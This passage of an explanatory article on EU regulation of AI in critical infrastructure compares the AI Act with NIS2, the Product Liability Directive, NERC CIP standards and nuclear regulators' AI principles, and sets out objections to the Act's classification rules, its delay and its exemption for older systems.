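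Providers of AI for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance and do not need an outside body's approval before sale, so a buyer that wants independent evidence has to ask for it in the contract. Breaches of the main duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (whichever is higher, for a large company).

### How the AI Act meets NIS2

NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity in essential and important services, covers a company's network and information systems whether or not they contain AI. Member states implement it through national law. It requires risk analysis, backups, incident handling, access control and supplier security. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be held liable for failures.

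Every critical entity under the resilience directive is also an "essential entity" under NIS2, so on the Commission's reading, every infrastructure operator with a high-risk system under point 2 has NIS2 duties. NIS2 also applies to the AI that the AI Act leaves out, including an optimiser on the plant's network and a defensive program that can block traffic.

The two laws overlap most on incident reporting. Suppose an intruder alters the readings of an AI pressure monitor, a main bursts and a hospital loses its water. Under NIS2, the water company must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Under the AI Act, the vendor normally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, but only two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

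The water company therefore needs to tell the vendor at once, even while its engineers are looking for the cause. NIS2 also covers incidents other than attacks, so a faulty update that disables the monitor may also have to be reported. The AI Act reduces duplicate reporting for providers that have equivalent duties under other EU law, but a small AI vendor may have none. A single incident form that records the facts needed for both laws would save time.

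The Digital Omnibus confirms that a product meeting the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, can count as meeting the corresponding cybersecurity requirements of the AI Act. This spares vendors some duplicate paperwork, but meeting these requirements does not show that a model chooses safe setpoints.

### Who pays for the damage

The AI Act sets duties and fines but does not decide who compensates the victims of an accident. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a defective AI controller floods a home, the homeowner can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The homeowner must still show a defect and its link to the damage, although a court can presume either when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

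The water company cannot claim compensation under the directive for its own broken main, because the directive protects individuals and excludes property used only for business. The company has to rely on national law or its contract, which should state who pays if a model fails within its specified conditions.

### The North American grid and nuclear plants

By contrast, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) applies its mandatory CIP cybersecurity standards to computers whose loss or misuse would harm the reliable operation of the main grid within 15 minutes. Coverage does not depend on how the vendor describes a system or whether it uses AI. An AI controller that can shut down a large power station would probably be covered, but a tool that comments on tomorrow's outage requests probably would not.

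CIP then requires measures such as access control, testing of changes and checks on suppliers. This avoids the EU's difficulty over what counts as a safety component, but the standards cover security, not the quality of a model's decisions. Separate NERC standards require certified staff in important real-time control positions, so a company cannot simply replace those staff with a language model.

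NERC's public work on AI in 2025 dealt partly with data centres as electricity customers. Its white paper *Characteristics and Risks of Emerging Large Loads* examined how sudden changes in their demand can affect the grid. In a 2024 event NERC reviewed, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand disconnected at almost the same time after a fault on a power line.

Nuclear regulators put the burden of proof on the licensee, the company that holds the plant's licence. In the United States, a licensee can make some changes without prior approval, but it must first assess in writing whether a change could make an accident more likely or create a new kind of malfunction. If so, it may need a licence amendment. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe with the new equipment.

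In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They started from existing safety principles and advised companies to consider how an AI system could fail and what would follow. This approach is stricter than the EU's for an AI controller, because uncertainty about the model counts against installing it. It is also expensive, and a small water company could hardly prepare a nuclear-style safety case for every pump.

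### Objections to the EU rules

The most immediate problem is the unclear boundary between management systems and safety components. According to Digital Watch's *The AI Act's fine line on critical infrastructure*, members of the European Parliament were already trying to separate the two while drafting the Act. The Commission's two examples of anomaly detection on the grid are too similar to help, although it can reply that plants differ. The final guidelines could explain how long staff have to check an alarm, and what happens if no alarm comes.

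The rules also give vendors a reason to describe a controller as an "energy optimiser", since the provider defines the intended purpose. The second condition in the definition limits this, if the final guidelines apply it to infrastructure. The backup test creates a better incentive, because a company that keeps an independent relief valve has a stronger argument that its AI is not high-risk.

Others object to the delay. The high-risk rules in Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them by 16 months. Rules for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. The law firm William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* notes that the draft guidelines appeared in the same week as the postponement. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups were urging EU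 leaders to support full enforcement.

The EU replies that companies lacked the standards they needed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others are still in development. The missing standards are a good reason for some delay, but the delay leaves plants without binding AI rules while vendors build AI into control systems.

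The exemption for older systems could last much longer than the delay. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit of a model before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. A utility could buy an exempt controller in 2029 and still be using it in the 2040s. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, and this deadline may apply to systems at some city-owned utilities.

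It is also unclear when retraining a model counts as a significant design change. A vendor might retrain a pump controller every month and change nothing else in the product. Infrastructure operators can avoid this uncertainty by requiring compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements in their purchase contracts now. The Commission notes that a critical entity can do this without telling the vendor that it is a critical entity.
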